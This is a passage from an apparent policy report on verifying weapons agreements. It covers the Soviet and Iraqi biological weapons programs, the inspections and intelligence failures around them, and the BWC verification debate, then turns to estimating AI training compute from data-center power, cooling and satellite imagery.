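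Meselson discussed the Sverdlovsk outbreak with Soviet health officials in Moscow in 1986, and in April 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present their case in the United States. Intelligence agencies followed these meetings closely, and Einsel briefed the CIA's deputy director two days after the first U.S. meeting (*Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, 1988). Meselson called the Soviets' tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible", while CIA analysts called it a fabrication. Later that year the Federation of American Scientists published Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* alongside an appeal to the next administration to review the government's claims objectively.

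The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the whole Soviet Union had about 700 human anthrax cases in 1978, of which roughly 17 would have been intestinal and eight inhaled. It argued that hundreds of inhalation cases in one city could not have been normal. This was a good argument if the diagnosis was right, but Meselson questioned the diagnosis. A large batch of infected meat could also produce far more intestinal cases than usual.

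The agencies were right about the cause but wrong about part of the explanation. Researchers later rediscovered 1950s studies indicating that people can fall ill weeks after inhaling the spores. A single release could therefore account for the whole outbreak, and the absence of intestinal cases, which had made Meselson suspicious, no longer needed explaining.

### Plotting the victims against the wind

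Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, told President Bush in February 1992 that an accident at a biological warfare installation had caused the outbreak. Meselson led a team to the city that June, and some of its members returned in August 1993. Using a list of 68 people who had died, they visited surviving relatives and asked where each victim had lived and where he or she had been during the working day in early April. When they plotted the answers on a map, the daytime locations formed a clear pattern but the home addresses did not.

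Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) report in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* that most victims had worked or lived in a narrow zone between the military facility and the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax farther south along the same line, which ran parallel to the northerly wind that had prevailed shortly before the outbreak. The team concluded that a cloud of spores from the facility had caused the epidemic.

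The tainted-meat story cannot easily explain this map. Contaminated meat would have spread through shops and kitchens, so the victims' home addresses should have shown the clearest pattern. It would also have been a strange coincidence for the animals to die directly downwind of the human victims. The visitors also examined preserved autopsy slides, which showed damage between the lungs characteristic of inhaled anthrax.

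Russian critics objected that only 2 percent of that month's readings at the city's airport showed northerly winds, and that the wind had changed by the following day. This helps Meselson's case more than it hurts it, because if the wind rarely blew in that direction, the victims were unlikely to line up with it by chance, and the release can be dated to the few hours when it did. A better objection is that the list of victims came from the authorities and may have been incomplete. But the missing victims would overturn the result only if there were many of them and most were outside the zone.

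### How many died, and how much escaped

The standard history cites official data of 95 infections and 68 deaths, and a Russian source who said the real numbers were higher. Estimates made soon after the outbreak vary far more. Two American intelligence reports from October 1979 mention 40 to 60 deaths, other early reports mention about 1,000, and a 1980 Air Force summary gives a range of 200 to 2,000. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote of hundreds of deaths. The figure of 68 is the best supported because investigators could connect it to named people, but it is a minimum. Far more people probably inhaled spores and survived. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, a news report on the 1994 study, puts the possible number of infections in the thousands.

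The amount of anthrax that escaped is still disputed, and it matters more for the treaty question. Meselson estimated the release at between a few milligrams and a gram. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated as much as 10 kilograms, ten thousand times Meselson's upper figure. William Patrick, a veteran of the American biological weapons program, said he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's estimate.

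The Defense Intelligence Agency's booklet also listed how much different kinds of accident might release, with a range of milligrams to grams for ordinary laboratory work. If Meselson's estimate is right, the release alone can't show that the laboratory was violating the treaty, which permits defensive work. The evidence of a violation comes mostly from people who knew the program. Alibek described industrial production of anthrax at Compound 19, and the standard history describes a unit that made dry spores for weapons. Geneticists later reconstructed the bacterium's genome from victims' tissue and found no sign of genetic engineering.

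The Russian Defense Ministry has kept offering innocent explanations. According to Wampler and Blanton, General Valentin Yevstigneyev said in 1998 that the institute had stored only a few ampoules of anthrax in 1979, for testing vaccines. But he acknowledged that a workshop there had built copies of small American biological bombs. He said staff took munitions to an island in the Aral Sea to observe the clouds the munitions produced, and that this was necessary to prepare for an enemy attack.

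### What the defectors added

Vladimir Pasechnik could explain the purpose of facilities that analysts knew mainly from the outside. According to The Spectator (1993), he was offered his own institute in Leningrad in 1975, when he was 38, an unusual honor. The institute opened in 1981, had about 400 staff, and worked on a form of plague that could survive in the air and resist antibiotics, and on ways to spread it from cruise missiles. Pasechnik had expected to develop medicines, and came to regret the work. In 1989 his superiors let him travel to France to sign a contract with a Toulouse equipment maker, and he went to the British embassy in Paris instead.

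Western analysts had focused on the Defense Ministry's institutes. Pasechnik told them that Biopreparat was developing weapons too, and that institutes they might have taken for separate medical laboratories belonged to one program. His account was the basis for the claim in the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* that the program was ten times larger than Western estimates.

FAS doesn't explain how anyone arrived at "ten times larger," but counting facilities gives a similar result. Zilinskas lists four major Defense Ministry sites, and adding Biopreparat's roughly 40 facilities makes about 44, or eleven times as many. Counting people gives a much smaller increase. FAS puts about 10,000 people in the Defense Ministry's weapons laboratories and another 25,000 to 32,000 in the wider network, so the total is about four times the Defense Ministry's share. The figure is therefore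 more believable for sites than for staff, and it doesn't mean that the Soviet Union had ten times as many weapons.

Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990. Soviet leaders denied everything, although documents that Hoffman (2010) published show that they were debating the cover-up among themselves. Alibek says he delivered Biopreparat's draft reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who told him that he knew what work Alibek did and that nothing in the document was true.

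Alibek defected in 1992 and confirmed the scale that Pasechnik had described. He was in a better position to know, since Pasechnik had run one institute and Alibek had helped run all of Biopreparat. Their agreement is good evidence about Biopreparat but weaker evidence about the army's part of the program, which neither had directed.

### Did the satellites fail?

American intelligence correctly suspected all four Defense Ministry sites on Zilinskas's list at some point. By 1980 it had aerial or satellite photographs of three of them, as well as of the Biopreparat plant at Omutninsk. The common lesson that satellites missed the largest biological weapons program in the world is therefore wrong if taken literally. On this evidence, analysts saw the buildings but failed to establish what they were for.

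A skeptic of this reading could argue that the failure was one of collection, since satellite pictures couldn't show whether a tank held a vaccine strain or a weapon, and the agencies had no source inside the program. Lexow and Hoptman had themselves asked for "more emphasis on covert penetration". The declassified documents also don't show that analysts had identified Biopreparat's main institutes at Obolensk and Koltsovo, or the plant at Stepnogorsk, as weapons sites. Satellites may have photographed all of them many times, but the pictures were of little use if nobody had a reason to study them.

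There is also an argument that poor collection was not to blame. The agencies had pictures of the emergency at Sverdlovsk months before they understood them, and by 1985 they had a report that civilian factories would switch to making weapons. In 1975 officials had enough evidence to question Moscow and chose not to. Bolder interpretation might have exposed the program sooner, but it would also have produced more false accusations. The yellow rain charge was a bold interpretation, and its failure made the correct charge about Sverdlovsk harder to believe. In 1985 the CIA counted more than 75 Soviet institutes and universities with genetic engineering programs, and treating them all as suspects would have raised many false alarms.

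Judging by the public documents, civilian cover seems to explain what analysts missed. Imagery helped them find military sites, where fences and barracks gave them a reason to be suspicious. It was much less useful for civilian factories, and more photographs of the same roofs would not have helped. The censored documents could change this conclusion, since they might contain a longer list of suspected sites or reports from unknown agents.

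The Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia* describes major construction at Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk, since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Better satellite images now let journalists follow such work themselves, but a new laboratory for defensive research could still look the same from above as one for weapons.

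## What inspectors could prove in Russia and Iraq

Satellite photographs could not show what a Soviet biological plant was for. In the 1990s, British and American teams went inside suspected plants in the Soviet Union, and then in Russia, with their hosts' consent. United Nations inspectors entered suspected plants in Iraq on the orders of the Security Council. Officials in both countries lied to the visitors, who could rarely tell from the equipment alone whether the officials were lying.

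### Four institutes in January 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev invited a joint British and American team to visit Biopreparat in 1990, after both governments had confronted him with Pasechnik's information. Diplomats then had to agree on how long the visits would last, how large the team would be, what it could record and which vaccinations its members needed. Kelly (2002) writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* that these long talks gave the Soviet side time to clean up and to prepare a cover story for each institute. David Kelly was a British government microbiologist and the only person who took part in all the visits in both directions.

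In January 1991 the team visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well, including Obolensk, Koltsovo and his own former institute in Leningrad. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted doing smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that chambers for explosive tests were for agricultural projects and that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

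The visitors saw no weapons. They inferred an offensive program from equipment that didn't fit its official explanation, from the rooms they could not enter, and from what Pasechnik had told them to expect. Without him they probably would not have known which rooms to ask for. Kelly concludes that the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account but produced no "smoking gun". The teams' reports remain classified, so outsiders rely largely on Kelly's summary. Alibek, who had been on the Soviet side during the visits, confirmed after he defected that the hosts had deceived the visitors.

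In December 1991, a Soviet team made a return visit to four American sites and found decaying storage bunkers, old production tanks and derelict lines for filling weapons, all left over from the program that Nixon ended in 1969. The Soviet side claimed that the United States was keeping a mothballed capability. Kelly regards this claim as an obvious attempt to match the Western accusation, but a suspicious visitor with no other information would have had trouble disproving the claim.

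### The agreement of 1992

Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive program after the Soviet Union dissolved, and in 1992 he publicly acknowledged that it had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Kelly thinks the visits encouraged him to do so. According to Zilinskas, high-level officials under Vladimir Putin later went back to describing the Soviet program as purely defensive.

In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to a wider set of visits in the Trilateral Agreement. Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. The agreement gave no such right to visit military sites, and the argument over how to visit them soon displaced nearly everything else the three governments had planned.

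British and American teams made four more visits in October 1993 and January 1994, to a veterinary virus institute at Pokrov, the factories at Berdsk and Omutninsk, and Obolensk for a second time. At the first three they found evidence of activity since 1975 that was hard to explain as civilian, including production areas hardened against attack and space for weapons-filling lines. They could not follow up everything they saw, because Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspect organizations and Russia defined a "site" by its legal owner. Inspecting a neighboring organization would have used up another of the four permitted visits.

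Later rules limited each visit to two days and required both sides to agree on its objectives beforehand. At a meeting in London in April 1994, the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own past programs, and the Russians gave nothing in return. A Russian presentation that October fell well short of what the other two governments expected. The talks ended without a formal break after the Russian foreign minister sent a letter in April 1996 that Washington did not answer.

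Over three years of visits, the teams entered seven different sites. Biopreparat alone had about 40, and the Defense Ministry never let them into any of its own. Kelly and Zilinskas both considered the army's part of the program the more important one. If they were right, the visits produced good evidence mainly about the less important part. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that the military institutes were still closed to outsiders.

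### Al Hakam

Iraq's biological program was far smaller than the Soviet one. *The Biological Weapons Programme*, a history by UNMOVIC, the second of the two UN commissions that inspected Iraq, estimates that the program probably cost tens of millions of dollars. UNMOVIC also considers it the most covert of Iraq's unconventional weapons programs.

Foreign companies had largely designed and built Iraq's main chemical weapons complex, and their presence exposed its purpose. Iraq therefore used no foreign contractors when it built Al Hakam, its main plant for biological agents, in the desert about 60 kilometers from Baghdad between March and December 1988. It also signed the contracts for the plant's equipment in the names of other Iraqi organizations, according to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005).

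The secrecy worked well against foreign intelligence. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces struck a baby milk factory they suspected and left Al Hakam untouched. After the war, governments gave the inspectors lists of suspect sites. None of the sites inspected because of those tips had been part of the program, and Al Hakam was not among them.

In April 1991 the Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. Iraq declared it had none. In May it listed Al Hakam as a civilian plant that would make vaccines or single-cell protein, a microbial animal feed. Officials later told inspectors that the plant produced a supplement for chicken feed and a bacterium that kills crop pests. According to the Middle East Policy Council, the samples they offered as proof were professionally made.

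Inspectors first visited the plant in September 1991. Their samples tested negative for biological warfare agents, but their report listed several things that were odd for a feed plant: air-defense units surrounded it, some of its structures looked like bunkers, its buildings stood far apart, and the economic case for its products was weak. The inspectors suspected Iraq had planned the plant as the next stage of a weapons program. They also assumed it could not yet have made dangerous microbes, because it lacked the safety features such work normally requires.

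That assumption lasted for years. Iraq had made anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam and had accepted more risk to its workers, but a 1994 inspection report concluded that the site could not be used to produce biological weapons. A former UNSCOM official cited by CBW Events later wrote that this conclusion had infuriated the commission's own weapons analysts. American analysts had made a similar mistake about Vozrozhdeniya Island.

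### Thirty-nine tons of growth medium

UNSCOM's breakthrough came from purchasing records. Microbiologists grow bacteria in a nutrient mixture called growth medium. A hospital uses a little to diagnose infections, far less than a factory needs. In autumn 1994, according to FAS, UNSCOM reviewed everything it knew about Iraq and tried to match the equipment and medium Iraq had acquired against what could be accounted for.

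In December the commission asked a few governments about sales to Iraq. JTA's *Israeli intelligence helped U.N. obtain Iraqi confession*, summarizing New York Times reporting, says that Israel provided copies of records for 10 tons of medium from Oxoid, a British company. The total was about 39 tons, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful* names the suppliers as Oxoid and Fluka Chemie, a Swiss firm. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM, kept the suppliers' names private at the time so that they would continue helping his investigators.

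An April report by the United Nations (1995) compares these imports with Iraqi hospitals' needs. A state purchasing body imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of medium in 1988. All of Iraq's hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the shipments would have lasted them about 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. Even if the hospitals had bought from nobody else, they could have used only about 1,000 kilograms, less than 3 percent of the total, before the guarantee ran out.

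Iraq said the order had been a one-time mistake on behalf of the Health Ministry. The packaging made this hard to believe. Medium spoils quickly once a container is open, so hospitals normally receive it in packs of a kilogram or less, but Iraq's medium had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The ministry had also kept making its usual small purchases, ordering a few kilograms of two types only months after the purchasing body had bought more than two tons of the same types.

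Inspectors found about 22 tons in storage. Iraq claimed that the other 17 tons had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraqi officials produced documents to support part of the story and later admitted that they had "recreated" them.

According to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, at least two members of the Security Council were pressing in March 1995 to lift the trade sanctions, but the evidence about the growth medium persuaded them that Iraq was hiding a major program. On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive program and had produced two agents in quantity at Al Hakam.

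The sanctions also helped push Iraq toward disclosure. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) recounts that Iraq's deputy prime minister had offered in May to discuss the biological program if the prospects for lifting the sanctions looked good. Because of the missing growth medium, Iraq could not get them lifted by denying everything.

### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

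Iraq still denied putting any agent into weapons, and it repeated the denial in a formal declaration on August 4. Three days later General Hussein Kamel, who had been in charge of the weapons programs, left Baghdad for Jordan. The government announced that he had been hiding information from its own leaders. On August 17 it withdrew the new declaration and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It also admitted producing agents at two more civilian facilities. On August 20 inspectors obtained a large cache of documents.

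Iraq had admitted the program's existence 37 days before Kamel left, so he did not expose it. His departure led Iraq to disclose the weapons and the other production sites, which inspectors could not have discovered from the growth medium. Iraq disclosed much of this because the government feared what he might say, and it made its main disclosures before Ekeus met him in Jordan.

Iraq said it had destroyed its agents and weapons in 1991, without witnesses and with few records. UNSCOM estimated that Iraq could have produced two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it claimed, according to *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*. In January 1999 the commission told the Security Council that it could not present a material balance for the biological program because neither side of the balance had a firm basis (United Nations, 1999).

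An unexplained gap can mean that there is a hidden stock or that someone destroyed the material without keeping records. UNMOVIC eventually concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed all its bulk agent in 1991, and the American-led group that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion reached a similar view. The missing growth medium was therefore good evidence that Iraq had made weapons agents in the past, but not that it still had them.

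### Why this would have worked poorly against Moscow

Iraq had to buy its growth medium abroad, so a second set of records existed in countries where Iraqi officials could not alter them. Iraq needed very little medium for legitimate uses, so the excess was easy to see. The inspectors could demand explanations and return as often as they liked, and Iraq faced continued sanctions if it did not answer. From April to October 1995 they made more than 150 inspections or visits to biological sites, over 20 of them to Al Hakam.

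The Soviet Union had none of these weaknesses. Biopreparat was part of an industry that grew microbes by the ton, so outsiders could not have traced most of its supplies through foreign sales records, and its Western purchases had an ordinary explanation.

The Soviet civilian industry was so large that a weapons program's use of growth medium would have been hard to detect. If Soviet factories had used 10,000 tons a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, Iraq's entire 39 tons would have been 0.4 percent of that, less than the likely error in any estimate. The mobilization plants make the problem worse because they did not need to use any medium for weapons until war approached, so until then even perfect accounts would have shown nothing missing. Accounting for AI chips is more promising to the extent that states depend on a few foreign suppliers, as Iraq did for growth medium.

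British and American officials also could not compel Moscow to cooperate, because the Soviet Union had not lost a war and could veto Security Council resolutions. They could only ask, and they had to weigh each request against everything else they wanted from Moscow in the early 1990s.

### Judging a biological plant from inside

Even in Iraq, where they had nearly every legal power they could want, inspectors visited sites that had made biological agents and did not recognize them. A foreign company had built the Al Dawrah plant, in the suburbs of Baghdad, to make foot-and-mouth disease vaccine. In 1990 the weapons program took it over, suspended the vaccine work and put up a few brick walls. UN teams visited from 1991 to 1995 and judged the plant legitimate because they saw no change to its original design. The program didn't need to make significant changes at another site, Al Fudaliyah.

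The equipment was dual-use, so finding it could not prove that a weapons program existed. UNMOVIC contrasts this with missiles and chemical weapons, where some parts and ingredients have no peaceful use. Inspectors could also fail to recognize the weapons themselves. In October 1991 UN chemical weapons inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs that Iraq had made for biological agents. The bombs had black stripes and an unusual internal coating, but the inspectors did not understand at the time what these meant.

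A program can also destroy its product and regrow it later from seed cultures. Iraq cleaned and renovated its sites before the first biological inspectors arrived. It reported importing 103 vials of bacterial reference strains and handed over 90 of them unopened. The other 13 were a problem because the contents of an opened vial can multiply and spread to any number of laboratories. UNMOVIC considered it virtually impossible to account for all the descendants.

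No set quantity separates a laboratory from a weapons program. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with a similar problem by listing chemicals and setting threshold amounts that trigger verification. The biological convention has neither lists nor thresholds, so an inspector has to judge the owner's intentions.

UNMOVIC therefore advises inspectors to combine sampling with interviews, financial and procurement records, and a study of who works with whom. Inspectors also need people who know the claimed civilian business. A specialist in animal feed might have seen sooner that Al Hakam's design and budget made little sense for a feed plant.

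### A changing footprint

Experts mostly expect newer biotechnology to leave inspectors less to find, but nobody has measured this. In 2005 UNMOVIC noted that some modern production equipment leaves fewer traces, and warned that evidence from sampling might become harder to get even as analysis improved. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues that rapid advances in biology have brought the convention to "a defining test".

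The change is easy to exaggerate, because a biological weapons program could already have a small footprint. Iraq's biological weapons group had a staff of ten at the end of 1985 and about 18 at its research site a couple of years later. Biopreparat had 40 sites because Soviet planners wanted many agents and enough capacity for a world war, and a state with smaller aims would have needed fewer.

Detection has improved as well. In 1996 inspectors found DNA from anthrax bacteria on fragments of munitions that Iraq had destroyed five years earlier. They knew where to dig because Iraq had told them. Better laboratory analysis can confirm a suspicion about a site, but it does little to help inspectors find that site among thousands of ordinary laboratories.

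### The argument over verifying the convention

The protocol that the United States rejected in July 2001 would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that flawed arrangements of this kind "actually increase the spectre of biological warfare". The worry was that an inspection system too weak to catch cheaters would certify them as innocent. The case of Al Hakam supports this argument, since inspectors with far stronger powers than the protocol offered had the plant on their list for four years before Iraq confessed.

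Drug companies also objected to inspections. Under the Trilateral Agreement, Russian teams visited two Pfizer sites in the United States in February 1994. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let them in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's commercial interests, but he counts the reaction of Pfizer, and later of the industry's trade association, among the reasons for the American rejection seven years later.

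Supporters could defend the protocol without claiming that it would catch every violator. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, argues that a working mechanism would have left less room for loose accusations and given members a legitimate way to investigate them. One of the trilateral visits supports her argument. Russia suspected Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool, of making anthrax, but the company had actually packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. It admitted the Russian team in March 1994 and, by Kelly's account, had little difficulty showing that it had never done forbidden work. UNMOVIC adds that Iraq could not completely hide its program from an intrusive inspection system, and that inspections and sanctions together may have deterred it from restarting the program.

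Both sides can cite Iraq because the inspections there failed for four years and then succeeded. The success depended on powers that governments give inspectors only over a defeated country, and Kelly saw little prospect of anything similar for Russia. He expected that no existing procedure could establish whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. The protocol therefore probably would not have found Biopreparat by itself. It could still have been useful once Pasechnik had defected, because it would have given Britain and the United States the right to demand an investigation instead of negotiating for an invitation.

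The protocol's supporters tried to keep the negotiations alive at a conference of the convention's members in late 2001. Less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The other delegations were dismayed, and the conference adjourned for almost a year. The United States had its own ideas for dealing with cheating, including international investigations of suspicious outbreaks, but its proposals did not cover facilities and would have left the suspected state in control of the area. Such a system might have helped after Sverdlovsk, but not at Stepnogorsk, where no outbreak occurred.

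### The working group in 2026

*Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes the present system as three layers of obligations: legally binding, politically binding and voluntary. It says a fourth layer, verification, remains "elusive".

The working group that members set up in 2022 has a mandate wide enough to fill the gap. It may consider "possible legally-binding measures", according to the United Nations (2026) record of its eighth session, held in February. But compliance and verification is only one of its seven topics. According to CBW Events, the conference that created the group also proposed two new mechanisms, but these are for reviewing developments in science and for international cooperation and assistance, not for inspections.

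CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates discussed paragraphs on compliance and verification in February. They also agreed to a paragraph on expanding the convention's small support unit, but left the number of new staff blank, and were still negotiating the cooperation mechanism. The group's ninth session, in August, ran into the shortage of time already described. The group has to report to the convention's next review conference, the tenth.

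In late November 2026, Khotcholava was still urging members to cover the full range of threats, including those to agriculture and those that AI makes possible (*Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, 2026). A longer list would give the negotiators more to agree on.

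## Power, cooling and construction as visible signs

AI training is easier to measure than a biological weapons program. Anyone who knows the size of a training run in FLOP can estimate how many chips it needs and how much electricity they draw, and therefore how large a building and cooling system to look for.

### From FLOP to megawatts

The number of chips depends on the amount of computation and the time available:

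Number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in a real run. A site's power demand is the number of chips multiplied by the facility power per chip.

Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, using Nvidia H100s. Each chip has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and reaches 40 percent of that, so it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP during the run. The developer therefore needs about 145,000 chips, which draw about 200 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. Spreading the run over a year would reduce this to about 40,000 chips and 55 megawatts, but the developer might finish after its competitors.

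The footprint also depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, review eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set ceilings on training runs. The ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. With the same assumptions about the chips, the formula gives these footprints:

| Size of run (FLOP) | 100-day run | One-year run |
|---|---|---|
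| 10²⁷ | 290,000 H100s, 405 MW | 79,000 H100s, 111 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 H100s, 200 MW | 40,000 H100s, 55 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 H100s, 4 MW | 790 H100s, 1.1 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 290 H100s, 0.4 MW | 79 H100s, 0.1 MW |

The assumed chip speed is conservative. An H100 reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and nearly twice that with the 8-bit numbers common in frontier training. If utilization stayed at 40 percent, the 100-day run would need about 73,000 H100s and 100 megawatts. Utilization might fall at the higher speed, so the saving could be smaller.

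An estimate of 1.4 kilowatts per chip is reasonable for average use, but a builder has to install equipment for more than that. Nvidia rates its standard server of eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Adding Epoch AI's allowances for other computing equipment and for cooling raises this to between 1.7 and 2.0 kilowatts. Epoch AI also finds that data centers typically use only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, which puts average use at 1.0 to 1.6 kilowatts per chip. The 145,000 chips would therefore draw about 200 megawatts on average, but their owner would install equipment for 250 to 295 megawatts. Satellites photograph the installed equipment, so the site would look larger than its average power use suggests.

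Newer chips need less power for the same training run. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that one building in Abilene, Texas, holds 50,000 Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to 127,000 H100s, on 103 megawatts of IT power. The building's facility power is about 147 megawatts, or 2.9 kilowatts per chip. Using 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization, the example run would need about 29,000 of these chips and 85 megawatts of installed capacity for 100 days, compared with 130 to 150 megawatts for H100s. If the run were spread over a year, about 7,900 B200s and 23 megawatts would be enough.

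A country without access to the best chips has to hide more power use for the same training run. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of IT power. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 at Abilene. At these ratios, the example run would need about 150 megawatts of IT power on Huawei's chips and 60 on Nvidia's. Some of the difference may come from empty racks, since Epoch AI assumes only about three quarters of the racks at Horinger are in use.

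### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, because they move nothing, store almost no energy and lose only a negligible amount through the signals they send. A site that draws 200 megawatts therefore has to get rid of about 200 megawatts of heat for as long as the run lasts.

Large data centers usually remove heat with equipment on the roof or beside the building. An air-cooled chiller works like a big refrigerator and blows heat into the air through many small fans. A cooling tower evaporates water and has a few much larger fans. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team often has little direct information about a site's power, so it estimates the power from the cooling equipment, then uses that estimate to work out the computing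 capacity and cost.

Epoch AI looks in satellite pictures for cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. The analysts then count the cooling units and fans and measure the fans' diameter. They convert these measurements into cooling capacity with a statistical model they built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Power supplies and lights produce some of the heat, so the analysts divide the total cooling capacity by a "cooling overhead" to get the IT power.

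One of the method's best results comes from Google's data center in Omaha. A building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimated their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts by standard industry conversions. The match confirms how much heat the towers can remove, but not how much the computers produce. Epoch AI puts the IT power of the site's first building at only 79 megawatts, so an owner may install far more cooling than the computers need.

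According to the product specifications, true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, the model's predictions fell between 77 and 118 percent of it. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had used the same reference data to tune it. The researchers think each estimate of IT power has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is roughly 140 to 280 megawatts for a site estimated at 200.

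Misidentifying the equipment can produce much larger errors. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, but the units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The analysts noticed the mistake because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed an error of 50 percent.

Combining sources reduces this risk. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power for each building at Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its own models of cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Several of these sources exist only because the companies and local authorities published them.

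### A data center in Texas

Abilene is among the best documented AI data centers. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. According to Epoch AI, crews started clearing land for the first two of eight buildings at the end of May 2024. The site already had a 200-megawatt substation from 2022, which the owners enlarged in 2024. By late June 2025, Building 1 looked nearly finished and its chillers were in place. Oracle began delivering racks of chips that month.

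Epoch AI thinks Building 1 reached full operation around September 26, 2025, sixteen months after land clearing began. In a picture from that day, cars are parked neatly outside the building, while trucks and construction equipment still surround Building 2. Five gas turbines stand nearby, with five more under construction. Because the picture alone was not enough to date the building's full operation, Epoch AI also relied on an announcement from the developer, Crusoe, that the first phase was live, and on its judgment that three months was long enough to install 50,000 chips.

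The start of operation was generally harder to date than the construction. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, 2026, though few cars stood outside. A month later, Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational, enough for only the first two buildings, so Epoch AI put the start of Buildings 3 and 4 in late May. An observer who had only the pictures could easily have dated their start two months too early. Epoch AI's estimate that the whole site was running by November 1, 2026 is an extrapolation, because it assumes that the last two buildings took as long to fit out as Building 3.

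Forecasts were even less reliable. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI predicted that Abilene would pass one gigawatt of facility power in July 2026. That would take seven buildings at 147 megawatts each, but according to Epoch AI's later timeline, four were running in July and six in September.

These errors of a few months hardly matter to a monitor checking whether a huge site exists, but they matter more under a rule that forbids operation after a certain date. The completed site has 824 megawatts of IT power and about a million H100-equivalents, enough to finish the example run in a week with 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization.

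### Fans, vapor and parked cars

Small details in satellite images can show that a data center is running even if its owner says nothing. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so moving fan blades leave colored smears in the picture. At Meta's data center in Eagle Mountain, Utah, a few fans showed these smears in September 2025, which Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* interprets as a sign of testing. By May 2026, many fans showed them and cars stood at the entrances, which it treats as strong evidence that both buildings were operating.

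The analysts used the same signs at Horinger, along with water vapor above some of the cooling towers. Land clearing there began in three zones at once in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Epoch AI reports that two of the zones, but not the third, later had enough cooling to suggest AI work.

The clue distinguishes dense computing from lighter computing, but dense computing is not always AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think that satellite pictures are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, and that they may not always distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, although cooling equipment helps tell them apart.

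### Checking what companies announce

An FAS study compared satellite images of two sites with what companies and authorities had said about them. The study's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so it is only a partly independent check on that method.

The first site was a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that construction had begun, and a free satellite picture from the previous day confirms this. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but a picture from earlier that month shows workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had promised the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but it later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

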